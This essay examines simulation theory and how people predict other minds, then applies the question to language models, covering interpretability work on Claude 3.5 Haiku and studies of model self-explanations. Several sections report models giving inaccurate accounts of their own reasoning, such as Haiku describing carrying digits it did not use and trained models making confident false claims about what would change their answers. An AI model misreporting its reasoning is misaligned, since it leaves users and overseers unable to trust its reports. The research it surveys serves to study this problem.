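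The evidence from married couples supports Saxe better. The spouses could have made their cynical predictions by imagining a vainer version of their partner, but they would have needed a reason to imagine the partner as vainer, most obviously a general belief about people. Saxe allows that people might use such a belief to choose the inputs for a simulation, in which case both sides are partly right. But she points out that simulation theory then loses much of its appeal, because the observer still needs a theory of other minds.

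Nichols and Stich later drew a different lesson. They noticed that people predict some things badly, such as other people's biased decisions, and others well, such as what someone will infer from ordinary evidence. They proposed that the accurate predictions come from simulation and the inaccurate ones do not. Saxe objects that a rough theory is usually right as well, or nobody would keep using it. This seems correct. An accurate prediction is weak evidence of which method produced it, and the mug owners show that simulation also fails in characteristic ways. So the observer cannot work out how far to trust his picture of the neighbour by asking himself whether he simulated or theorised.

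### Clinicians and formulas

Hempel would have been more interested in whether a general rule can replace these guesses than in how people make them. Psychologists have compared clinicians with formulas at predicting whether a patient will relapse. The clinician reads the patient's file, perhaps talks to him, and makes a judgment. The formula gives facts such as his age and the number of earlier episodes a fixed weight derived from past cases, and adds them up.

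*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies that compared clinicians' predictions about human health and behaviour with predictions made by formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in between 33 and 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians did so in between 6 and 16 per cent. In roughly half the studies, the two were similarly accurate.

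This result reflects poorly on expert judgement, since a formula costs almost nothing to use, but it is less clearly evidence about simulation. A clinician who predicts a relapse may have imagined how the patient will feel on his first evening at home, or may have remembered a textbook, and the comparison does not distinguish the two. It tests how to combine information, and a formula may use facts that someone learned by talking sympathetically with the patient.

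Formulas also need many similar past cases and a question fixed in advance. The observer of Abel's neighbour could compile a winter's records and work out how likely a fire is at each temperature. He would then probably predict ordinary days better than he could by imagining the man's morning. But if he sees his neighbour leave for the station with a suitcase, he should ignore the formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, made the same exception for a man who goes to the cinema regularly but has just broken his leg. He also warned that experts find such exceptions too often. No such formula is available for Louis XIV's decision in 1688, because there are too few similar cases to derive one from, so historians have to rely on their judgement, even though it may be poor.

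### Re-enactment from evidence

Collingwood and Dray could both reply that these findings do not apply to re-enactment, in which a historian reasons from documents rather than just briefly imagining someone's day. Participants in the 25 experiments mostly received no new information to reason from, and nobody asked them why a person had acted. They had to name feelings, detect lies and predict opinions, impressions or tastes, such as a taste for bowling, which cannot be worked out by following another person's reasoning.

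This defence is sound but limited. The results count against the popular idea that people can learn what is in another mind by trying harder to imagine it, but they do not show that informed re-enactment fails. One of the experiments came a little closer to testing that. Eyal and colleagues had business students play a manager who wanted promotion and a senior partner who had doubts about him. After a twenty-minute appraisal, each student estimated how the other rated the manager's chances. Students given no instructions were off by 21 or 22 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. Those told to see the meeting through the other's eyes were off by 28 and 25. Neither difference was statistically significant, but there is no sign that the instruction helped, even though the students had just heard the other side argue its case.

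Defenders of re-enactment need to show that it adds something to the evidence it starts from. Suppose two groups of historians receive the same half of a minister's letters. One group reconstructs his reasoning, while the other only tabulates what he did on similar occasions. Both then predict decisions recorded in the other half. If the first group did better, especially where the minister departed from his habits, the result would justify some of the trust that historians place in re-enactment. If the groups did equally well, their accuracy would be due to the letters rather than to re-enactment.

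Even if the historians clearly won such a contest, that would not show that they understood the minister. The husbands and wives who asked about every statement predicted best in their experiment, and a husband may have learned by asking that his wife would like to spend a year in London or Paris. He could then predict her rating of that statement without knowing whether she wanted the museums, the food or a year away from her job. But he would need to know her reason to predict whether she would accept a friend's offer of a year in Rome, or her office's offer to send her to its Paris branch.

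## How different can a mind be before simulation fails?

A husband who wonders whether his wife wants to see Paris for its museums or its food can take for granted that her mind works much like his. Everyone who simulates another person makes a similar assumption, and Goldman made similarity between the two minds one of his conditions for successful simulation. To rely on this assumption, an observer needs some way to find out how alike the minds are.

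### Checking the resemblance

David Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, imagined watching the preparations for an operation in the days before anaesthetics. Someone lays out the instruments, puts the bandages in order and heats the irons, and the onlooker is terrified before the surgeon has begun. Bohlin (2009), in *Sympathy, Understanding, and Hermeneutics in Hume's Treatise*, suggests that the onlooker understands the patient's fear by feeling it himself. But Dennett's objection about the suspension bridge applies, because the onlooker may infer the patient's fear from his own only if he has evidence that such people generally react to operations this way. With that evidence, he could have predicted the fear from a generalisation about patients, without imagining anything.

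Gordon replies that an observer who imagines being the patient, rather than just being in the patient's place, makes no inference that needs support. Bohlin thinks this does not answer Dennett, because however the observer arrives at his interpretation, he can't tell it from a guess unless he has some evidence that he and the patient are alike.

Bohlin answers that following a law is different from knowing it. Two people with similar upbringings may follow the same patterns of thought although neither could state them. An observer can test this by checking whether their minds produce the same results, without examining how either mind works. Hume listed self-interest, friendship, nationality and distance in time or place among the things that make people respond differently, and he thought we could correct for them. He felt more warmly towards a loyal servant than towards Marcus Brutus, but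 thought he would have admired Brutus far more if he had known him equally well. Apart from these corrections, the observer presumes that people are alike until he learns otherwise, for instance that the patient has taken a strong painkiller or is a monk with long training in ignoring pain.

Bohlin admits that these rules are generalisations too, but they concern when people resemble one another rather than how their minds work. That seems enough to answer Dennett. The observer needs some general knowledge, though much less than a psychological theory.

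However, comparing results can't by itself show that two things will go on agreeing in new conditions. A pendulum clock and a spring-driven watch may agree on a mantelpiece for years, but at sea the rolling of the ship will upset the clock much more than the watch. To expect continued agreement, we need some reason to think the two work in the same way. With other people, that reason is our common ancestry and, usually, a good deal of common upbringing.

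### The medieval knight

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Peter Winch's example of a medieval knight. If understanding the knight required thinking exactly as he did, it is hard to see how anyone with a modern upbringing could understand him.

Suppose a medieval knight accused of treason offers to prove his innocence in single combat. A modern reader who imagines himself in the knight's position will think the offer reckless, since the better swordsman will win. The offer makes sense once the reader learns that the knight is innocent and believes God gives victory to the innocent. But a reader who adds only this belief may wrongly expect the knight not to practise with his sword. To avoid this mistake, the reader has to know what else the knight believed, perhaps that God helps those who prepare. He must learn this from chronicles and sermons, not from his own imagination.

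Stueber warns against leaving our own beliefs in the simulation and concluding that the knight must have been bluffing. He also warns against the opposite mistake of thinking the knight so primitive that he had no reasons we could follow. The encyclopedia's article on empathy adds that nobody can literally become another person, so we should not judge an interpretation by that standard. Readers of different backgrounds will see the knight somewhat differently, but they can criticise one another's interpretations. If the person they are interpreting is alive, they can also ask him, and he can object to what they say about him.

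The knight is an easy case in some ways. His beliefs are strange to us, but he hears, sees and fears a sword much as we do. A reader who knows enough about the period can simulate him by changing only the beliefs.

### Different senses

Philosophers who say that understanding requires like minds usually mean minds with similar beliefs, desires and values. Dinishak (2023), in *Empathy, Like-mindedness, and Autism*, thinks this leaves out differences in how people perceive and move. She asks what non-autistic people fail to understand about autistic people, whereas most research on autism has focused on why autistic people have trouble understanding others.

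One of her examples is Matt, an autistic man whose mother took him through a car wash when he was a schoolboy. The brushes sounded to him like machine-gun fire, and he was terrified but couldn't explain why. Anyone who imagined being in his seat would have heard a car wash and concluded that he was making a fuss about nothing. Another autistic man, Charles Hale, reports that he may be frowning when he thinks he ought to smile, so people believe he hasn't understood them. Observers often regard hand-flapping as a meaningless symptom, but some autistic people say it helps them feel where their bodies are. Observers also make the opposite mistake of seeing intent where there is none. Some autistic people walk away mid-conversation without meaning to, and the other person assumes they wanted to avoid him.

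Simulation theorists advise an observer to set aside any beliefs and desires the other person does not share. Dinishak doubts that this is enough when a non-autistic observer tries to understand an autistic person. The differences between them begin in infancy and affect what a person notices, how he moves and how others treat him, so the observer would have to set aside much of his own way of perceiving the world. If he could, he might not have enough left in common with the autistic person to use himself as a model. Dinishak concludes that non-autistic people may be unable to understand some autistic people's reasons by simulation, although there may be other ways to understand them.

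Dinishak's examples do not quite establish this. Once Matt has described the noise, most people can imagine sitting in a car under machine-gun fire and see why he panicked. They had failed before because they did not know what he heard. But whatever frightened him next might surprise them just as much. She also warns that autism varies too much for us to generalise far from individual reports, and she cites no measurements of how often non-autistic observers are mistaken.

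The difficulty is mutual. Peter Myers, writing with Simon Baron-Cohen and Sally Wheelwright, conceded in a footnote that each group is "mindblind to the other." But giving up on simulation too soon risks replacing a poor simulation with a poor theory. Dinishak quotes a woman with borderline personality disorder who said that people stopped treating her actions as having reasons as soon as she was diagnosed.

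### Extremists

Violent extremists mostly see and hear as other people do, and many of them explain their motives at length. According to the encyclopedia's article, which cites Stueber and Quassim Cassam, we still have great difficulty taking their point of view and understand it only in fragments at best.

The parts of another mind that we can simulate can be large, even when we can't simulate the whole. Suppose a man plans to attack strangers in the name of a cause. An observer can easily work out why he lied to his sister about where he was going and paid for everything in cash, because anyone with a secret plan would do the same. She can follow nearly every step from his aim to his means. But when she tries to imagine finding the cause a good reason to kill, she meets what philosophers call imaginative resistance, as most of us do with school shooters.

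This may be unwillingness rather than inability. Many extremists once had ordinary concerns, and some have since returned to them, so minds like ours can evidently come to see such an act as justified. An observer who read enough of what the man had read, and let herself feel his grievances, might come uncomfortably close to seeing the act as he did.

She can't use simulation to predict which of the many people who share the grievance will act on it. The generalisation about isolated and depressed people does not help much either, since it fits a very large number who never do such things.

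### The bat

In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat, because we lack the physical equipment for a bat's experiences. Most bats find their prey by calling and listening for the echo. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so the echo from a moth 1.7 metres away returns after about ten milliseconds, and the echo from one half as far away returns after five. A biologist who knows this and has watched enough bats can predict rather well when one will turn, but like Mary in her black-and-white room, she still does not know what it is like to perceive a moth by its echo.

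Yet she can explain much of what the bat does in ordinary terms. It turned left because it was hungry and there was a moth to its left. This works because the bat is a mammal that has to eat and because, as Gordon says, we often make sense of behaviour just by looking at the facts in the other's surroundings. But she can't learn how the bat hears by simulating it, and the bat can't correct her as Matt could correct his mother.

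According to the encyclopedia's article, philosophers who write about this problem increasingly hold that understanding another's experience comes in degrees, depending on how similar the two are and what experiences the observer has had. On this view, there is no fixed degree of difference at which simulation fails. A bat's hunger and fear are close to ours, but its hearing is very different. Simulation may therefore work for some questions about a mind but not others.

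### The character and the process

Unlike bats, language models share none of our biology, but they produce fluent English, including apparent reports of what they think and want. A language model is a program that continues a text without a programmer writing out what it should say. During training, a procedure adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights until the model assigns high probabilities to the words that come next in its training texts. Given "The neighbour was cold, so he lit a", it assigns a high probability to "fire", a lower one to "candle" and almost none to "piano". The model selects a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT by training these models further, partly on people's ratings of their answers.

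Anyone who tries to simulate a chatbot has two possible targets. One is the character that speaks in the text, who is usually patient, well informed and eager to help. The other is the process that produces the text. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. We can then describe the character in ordinary psychological terms without assuming that the process has the same psychology.

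They illustrate the difference with a game of twenty questions. A human player who says she has thought of an object has one in mind, and her answers depend on it. A chatbot also writes that it has thought of something, answers the questions, and finally reveals that it was, say, a mouse. But if the user has the program generate the last reply again, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. A reader who simulated the character would suppose that she had been thinking of a mouse all along, when the program need not have settled on any object before naming one. Some newer models, however, write hidden notes before they answer, and one of them could record "mouse" at the start and consult the note each time.

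Knowing how a model was trained can also improve a simulation of its character. Suppose a model trained on texts up to 2021 still tells users in 2023 that France are football's world champions, although Argentina won the title in 2022. A reader who imagines a well-informed person will expect this answer only if they imagine that person in 2021.

Readers can simulate a chatbot's character as they simulate Anna Karenina, even though neither exists. They take the beliefs and wishes that the text gives the character and work out what the character would do. But Tolstoy had settled what Anna would do before anyone read about her, while a chatbot's character lasts only as long as the process keeps producing text that fits it.

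### Can we empathise with ChatGPT?

Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that the system has no point of view for us to take up. She mainly discusses ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a passing mention of version 5.1. She gives a separate argument for each of three accounts of empathy. The first concerns emotion and draws partly on Bailey's account of humane understanding:

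- Empathising with an agent requires that the agent has emotions and that we feel something similar or take account of what it feels.
- So if ChatGPT has emotional states, it is possible to empathise with it.
- ChatGPT has no emotional states.
- Therefore we cannot empathise with it.

Her next argument concerns values:

- Empathising requires understanding what another agent values in the way the agent values it.
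- So there must be something in particular that ChatGPT values.
- There is nothing in particular that it values.
- Therefore we cannot empathise with it.

The last concerns beliefs:

- ChatGPT has no substantive beliefs about the world or itself, because it does not evaluate any sentence it produces as true or false.
- Therefore we cannot empathise with it by sharing or understanding its beliefs.
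- So we cannot empathise with it cognitively.

The second premise about emotion is unnecessary, since the conclusion already follows from the premises on either side of it. The reasoning is otherwise sound enough, and the conclusion depends entirely on whether ChatGPT lacks emotions, values and beliefs.

Currie's evidence for this is uneven. She quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no personal preferences, but acknowledges that a critic might attribute that answer to its training. She also relies on tests by James Strachan and colleagues in which GPT models had trouble judging whether someone had made a tactless remark on purpose. Strachan's team concluded that the models had been too cautious to commit to an answer, not that they had failed to make the inference, and Currie says she disagrees.

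Currie's better argument about belief comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Someone who really believes that women are as intelligent as men will say so, but he will also treat the women he meets accordingly and not be surprised when one says something clever. Currie argues that ChatGPT has no such wider pattern of behaviour. If a user tells it that someone called Linda is a feminist, it will repeat this, but its responses elsewhere will not change, because its weights stay the same until its makers train it again.

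The argument about values depends on what a particular system can do. Currie allows that there would be something it is like for GPT to have its own values if it could either combine several senses and make evaluative judgements, or investigate the world on its own in pursuit of goals. GPT-4o already handled images as well as text, and developers now give language models tools to search the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Perhaps none of this amounts to having goals in her sense, but she would have to argue that separately for such systems.

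Currie also accepts that we can empathise with characters in novels, because we can imagine goals for them. So her arguments count against empathising with the process, but not obviously against empathising with the character. She would reply that a chatbot has no point of view except the one we project onto it. But the text limits what we can project, because a reader who thought the patient assistant was bored and spiteful would soon make bad predictions.

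### Beliefs and desires

Other philosophers think that language models may have beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that they have both beliefs and desires, because they can answer questions and make suggestions. That reason seems insufficient, since a searchable railway timetable can also answer questions.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein take a more careful approach, asking whether language models meet the conditions that existing theories set for representing the world. One of their main examples is a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers then trained a second program to read the board from the model's internal activity. It classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers left out of the training data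 all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model still played legally in those games, which it could not have done by remembering games it had seen.

This is strong evidence that a model can represent something beyond the words it was trained to continue, at least for a small world with fixed rules. Goldstein and Levinstein also answer the complaint that a chatbot cannot change its mind. Its weights stay the same during a conversation, but what the user says early on affects its later answers, much as new evidence would. It loses this information when the conversation ends, but people forget things too.

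Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about desires. On an influential view held by Dennett and Davidson, something has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and they are the best explanation of it. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. A chatbot meets this condition only if its output is stable enough to promote goals. They find suggestive evidence in how models play games but do not think it settles the matter. If the same chatbot recommends saving money to one user and spending it to another who phrased the question differently, it is hard to say which it wants.

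In *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, van Dijk (2025) argues that attributing beliefs is justified if it is useful, and that asking whether the beliefs are real is the wrong approach. In a chapter first published in 2023 as a paper with three colleagues, he points out that we do not observe other people's mental states either. When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we say that she wants to catch the bus and expect her to wave at the driver, without having to know anything about her nerves and muscles. We may also say that a chatbot has confused two people with the same name, if that helps. Such descriptions would help much less with a Mars rover, which engineers have to land using physics.

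Van Dijk accepts that scientists may still refuse to talk this way, because they want a description that also fits what they know about brains and machines. His view is attractive, but he overlooks a difference between the woman and a chatbot. When we say the woman wants to catch the bus, we rely both on her past behaviour and on good reason to think she works as we do. With a chatbot, we have only the record of agreement, as the owner of the clock and the watch had. So whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to a chatbot depends on how well people who do so predict what it will do next.

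### Predicting what a model will do

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied part of this question in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people whether one question had been answered correctly and asked them to predict success on another. Across about 19,000 such judgements, covering 79 subjects and tasks, people generalised in consistent ways. For example, we expect someone who can solve a hard physics problem to manage simple arithmetic. The models did not always fit these expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes had led people to trust them on questions they got wrong.

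Those models are now out of date and their successors make fewer mistakes, but users' habits have probably changed less. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people judge an AI system by what humans find easy or hard. If it fails at something easy for a person, they conclude that it must be bad at most things, which does not follow for a machine. They are projecting onto AI as thirsty gym-goers did onto lost hikers, though AI is much less like the people judging it.

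In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's answers with its usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A person who explains something at length usually knows about it, so the readers were following a rule that works quite well among people. All three studies concern whether an answer will be correct, not what a model will say or do in general. Someone might predict the tone of a chatbot's reply very well by simulating the character without knowing whether its arithmetic is right.

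### Can a model predict itself?

If a simulator works better the more it resembles its target, a language model should be the best simulator of itself. Felix Binder and colleagues tested something like this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical cases, such as whether their reply to a request would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a different model on records of the first model's actual behaviour and compared the two models' predictions. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly just under half the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only about a third of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself changed too.

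Binder and colleagues suggested that the model may simulate itself, working out what it would answer and then reporting some feature of that answer. This resembles Gordon's account of how people predict what they would do if they heard footsteps in the basement. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks and disappeared when the model had to predict features of longer texts.

A model may also predict itself better than a very different model can, even if it has no special access to its own workings. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked for such access in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 models questions such as which of two sentences was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those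 of a nearly identical model. Resemblance between models therefore explains their results, at least for grammar and word prediction.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used a more direct test. He inserted a pattern of activity associated with a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models named the concept about a fifth of the time under the most favourable conditions. Resemblance alone can't easily explain this, since the text of the conversation contained no clue. But such a low success rate makes the reports of limited use, and noticing an inserted concept falls far short of knowing why one gave an answer.

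People who have access to a language model can get a better prediction than any of these by running an exact copy of it on the new question. If they also copy the random choices it uses to select each word, they should get practically the same answer. The copy meets both of Goldman's conditions perfectly, which no observer of Abel's neighbour could do. But when that observer imagines being cold and decides to fetch wood, he also finds a reason for going. Someone who runs the copy may learn only what the model will write, and may understand what produced the new text no better than he understood what produced the first.

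## When does an explanation of a trained model's behaviour count as understanding it?

Someone who runs an exact copy of a language model can predict its next answer without knowing why it will give that answer. People usually explain the answer by citing a regularity, a mechanism or a reason. A regularity describes what the model generally does, such as adding two-digit numbers correctly. A mechanism describes which parts of the model produced the answer and how. A reason is a consideration in favour of the answer. An observer may attribute one to the model, or the model may state one when a user asks.

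Regularities come closest to Hempel's laws and are the easiest to find, because we only have to watch what the model does. If a model nearly always gets two-digit sums right, we can expect it to write 95 when a user asks for 36 + 59. But Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that such regularities usually hold only in settings close to those where they were found. The same law of gravitation covers a falling stone and the Moon in its orbit, whereas language models have solved research-level mathematics problems and also written that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A regularity about sums therefore passes the test of new cases as long as they are sums of the same sort. It can't pass the test of interventions inside the model, because it describes only the model's behaviour.

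Mechanistic interpretability looks for mechanisms in a model's weights and in its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a particular text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses an example from grammar to explain why a model may not use the information that researchers find there. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can often work out from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. To test whether models use this information, other researchers erased it, and the models became worse at choosing the verb. This is much like Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it, except that here an experimenter can remove the information and see what changes.

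Researchers can also strengthen a pattern of activity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern in one of Anthropic's models that appears when a text or picture refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The pattern clearly affects what the model writes, but that strength is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the pattern does in an ordinary conversation.

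### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic published the best-known attempt to trace a mechanism in a commercial model as two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024.

The main obstacle was that a single artificial neuron usually has several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a second, more readable program to imitate much of Haiku's calculation. This program has 30 million units called features, many of which become active for one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how active features raised or lowered each other's activity, then kept only the features that mattered most to the answer.

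When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it follows several paths at once. One estimates the total. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for totals near 92. Another path works out only the last digit. It contains something like an entry in a memorised addition table, which becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together the two paths are enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision.

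The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so Haiku's explanation of this sum was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues think this happened because Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until they produced the right totals.

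A person who simulates Haiku will add 36 and 59 in their own head. Someone who learned to carry at school will suppose that the model carries, and someone who adds 60 to 36 and then subtracts 1 may suppose that the model does that. Both will correctly predict that it writes 95 but be wrong about how it gets there, because the simulation fails Goldman's second condition, that the two processes be relevantly similar. The model's own statement won't correct the person who carries, since it describes the method that person used.

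These accounts agree about any new sum. They differ about what would happen if someone disturbed the step that adds 6 and 9:

| Account of how the model adds | 27 + 45 | 36 + 59, with the step for 6 + 9 disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| It usually gets sums right (regularity) | 72 | No prediction |
| It carries (the model's statement) | 72 | Anything from 80 to 98 |
| It rounds 59 to 60 (one observer's simulation) | 72 | 95, because there is no such step |
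| It combines an estimate with a last digit (mechanism) | 72 | Wrong last digit, but a total still close to 95 |

In the schoolbook method, the tens depend on the ones because there may be a 1 to carry. Without the sum of 6 and 9, a person using this method knows only that the total is between 80 and 98. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the features for 6 + 9, Haiku's answers spread over a range of only about five. When they instead suppressed the features for the rough size of the two numbers, Haiku calculated the last digit as before. The two parts evidently work more or less independently, as the graph had suggested, which the schoolbook method doesn't allow.

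Some of their other interventions are weaker evidence than they look. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. But a child who misread 36 as 39 and carried correctly would also write 98. Suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91, though by the same reasoning we would expect 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers not to make too much of these digits.

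The explanation does better on new cases. The feature for 6 + 9 also becomes active in texts that contain no explicit sums, including the reference lists of scientific papers. In one such list, the model has to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This result is much more impressive than another correct sum because it tests the mechanism in a setting that nobody had in mind when they first described it.

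### How far the mechanism is known

The addition example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The readable program reproduces Haiku's calculation imperfectly, and the graphs don't explain how the model directs its attention from one word to another.

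Sometimes this leaves out what we most want to know. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended and gave it three dates to choose from. The graph showed that the model wrote "B" because it had identified option B as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers for general readers, says that a model's developers don't understand how it does most of what it does.

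Other researchers describe addition differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers roughly as points on a helix. To add two numbers, a model combines rotations, much as we move the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, moving nine places on from 6 brings the hand to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* similarly reports that some layers of a model estimate the size of the total, while others work out facts such as whether it is even or odd.

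The clock and the addition table can both be accurate descriptions, just as we can describe a real clock by its gears or by the angles of its hands. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. They also note that some of the features they found, such as one for totals beginning with 9, don't fit the rotation account. We would have to choose between the accounts only if they led us to expect different results from the same intervention.

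Researchers can give a more complete account of a model built for one task. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small model to add six-digit numbers and worked out the procedure it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger model, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger model gave accurate answers and used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. This is good evidence that they had found something the models could use, but a model that does only arithmetic is much easier to explain than Haiku.

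### Can people predict a model from its explanations?

Tracing mechanisms requires access to a model's weights and a lot of expertise. Many researchers test explanations in an easier way, by checking whether the explanations help people predict what a model will do. In machine learning, a model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. This is broader than simulation in Goldman's sense, because the person doesn't have to imagine being the model and can score just as well by using a list of rules.

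Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates with two small neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In a forward test, the students studied examples of a network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. Then they studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions. In a counterfactual test, they saw an input with the network's output and predicted the network's output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

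Hase and Bansal also made sure that the networks were wrong on half the test items, so that students could not score well by ignoring the network and judging the reviews themselves. If a network judges 80 per cent of reviews correctly, a student who judges them well can predict about 80 per cent of its outputs without paying it any attention.

One network judged the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to be positive. Students had to predict whether it would still judge the sentence positive after a program changed "sucks" to "bothers" and altered a few other words. An explanation from a method called LIME showed that "funny" and "moment" had pushed the network towards a positive judgement and "sucks" had pushed it towards a negative one. Since "funny" and "moment" were still there, the judgement would probably stay the same, and it did. Three of six predictions were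 right before the students saw explanations from LIME or another method, and five of six were right afterwards.

Only two of the twenty comparisons showed a definite improvement. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent. A method that shows the most similar example the network relies on raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by almost 10 points, from an average of 63 per cent. With twenty comparisons, we would expect about one to look significant by chance, so even these two results need some caution.

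The students also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with better predictions, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest connection. Judging the explanations by these ratings would therefore have revealed little about which ones improved the students' predictions.

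In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied the same kind of test to language models that explain themselves in ordinary English. In one example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to find a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how the model would answer a similar question.

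Chen and colleagues scored each explanation by asking what it implied about related questions:

precision = implied answers that the model actually gives ÷ all implied answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the questions it covers

Suppose we write ten related questions, and the explanation implies an answer to six of them. If the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, the precision is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If the average similarity between pairs of the six questions is 0.3, the generality is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. An explanation that mentions only pork in Morocco might be precise but would cover a narrow range of questions. An explanation about what people eat in general would cover a wider range, with more chances of being wrong.

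On yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Explanations the models wrote before answering were not substantially better than those they wrote afterwards. Precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, so the measure does detect bad explanations. But precision was unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, so developers who train models to produce explanations that people like have no reason to expect more accurate ones.

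These models are now old. Chen and colleagues also collected predictions only from people who had the explanation, so we can't tell how many they would have got right without it. Newer experiments make that comparison. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a second question, then predicts the model's second answer once without an explanation and once with one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar two-stage procedure to both people and language models.

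Longer answers are harder to score because few people could predict a whole paragraph word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore lets the reader infer a set of possible outputs and counts the prediction as correct if the set includes the model's actual output. This is reasonable, but a cautious reader can be right by predicting very little. For instance, someone who expects a medical answer to recommend "seeing a doctor or resting" will seldom be wrong. So the paper also requires the explanation to narrow the possibilities considerably.

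The results for recent models are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, using five other language models as predictors. The models' ordinary explanations did not help the predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, but these claims were often false. Mayne and colleagues had reported a more positive result earlier in 2026, and *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the results may differ because the tasks did.

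The strong predictors presumably did better on their own because they could already predict much of what the models would do, and false explanations led them away from good guesses. The same may be true of people. A user who has worked with a chatbot for months might predict it better by remembering what it did last time than by reading its explanation of its own behaviour.

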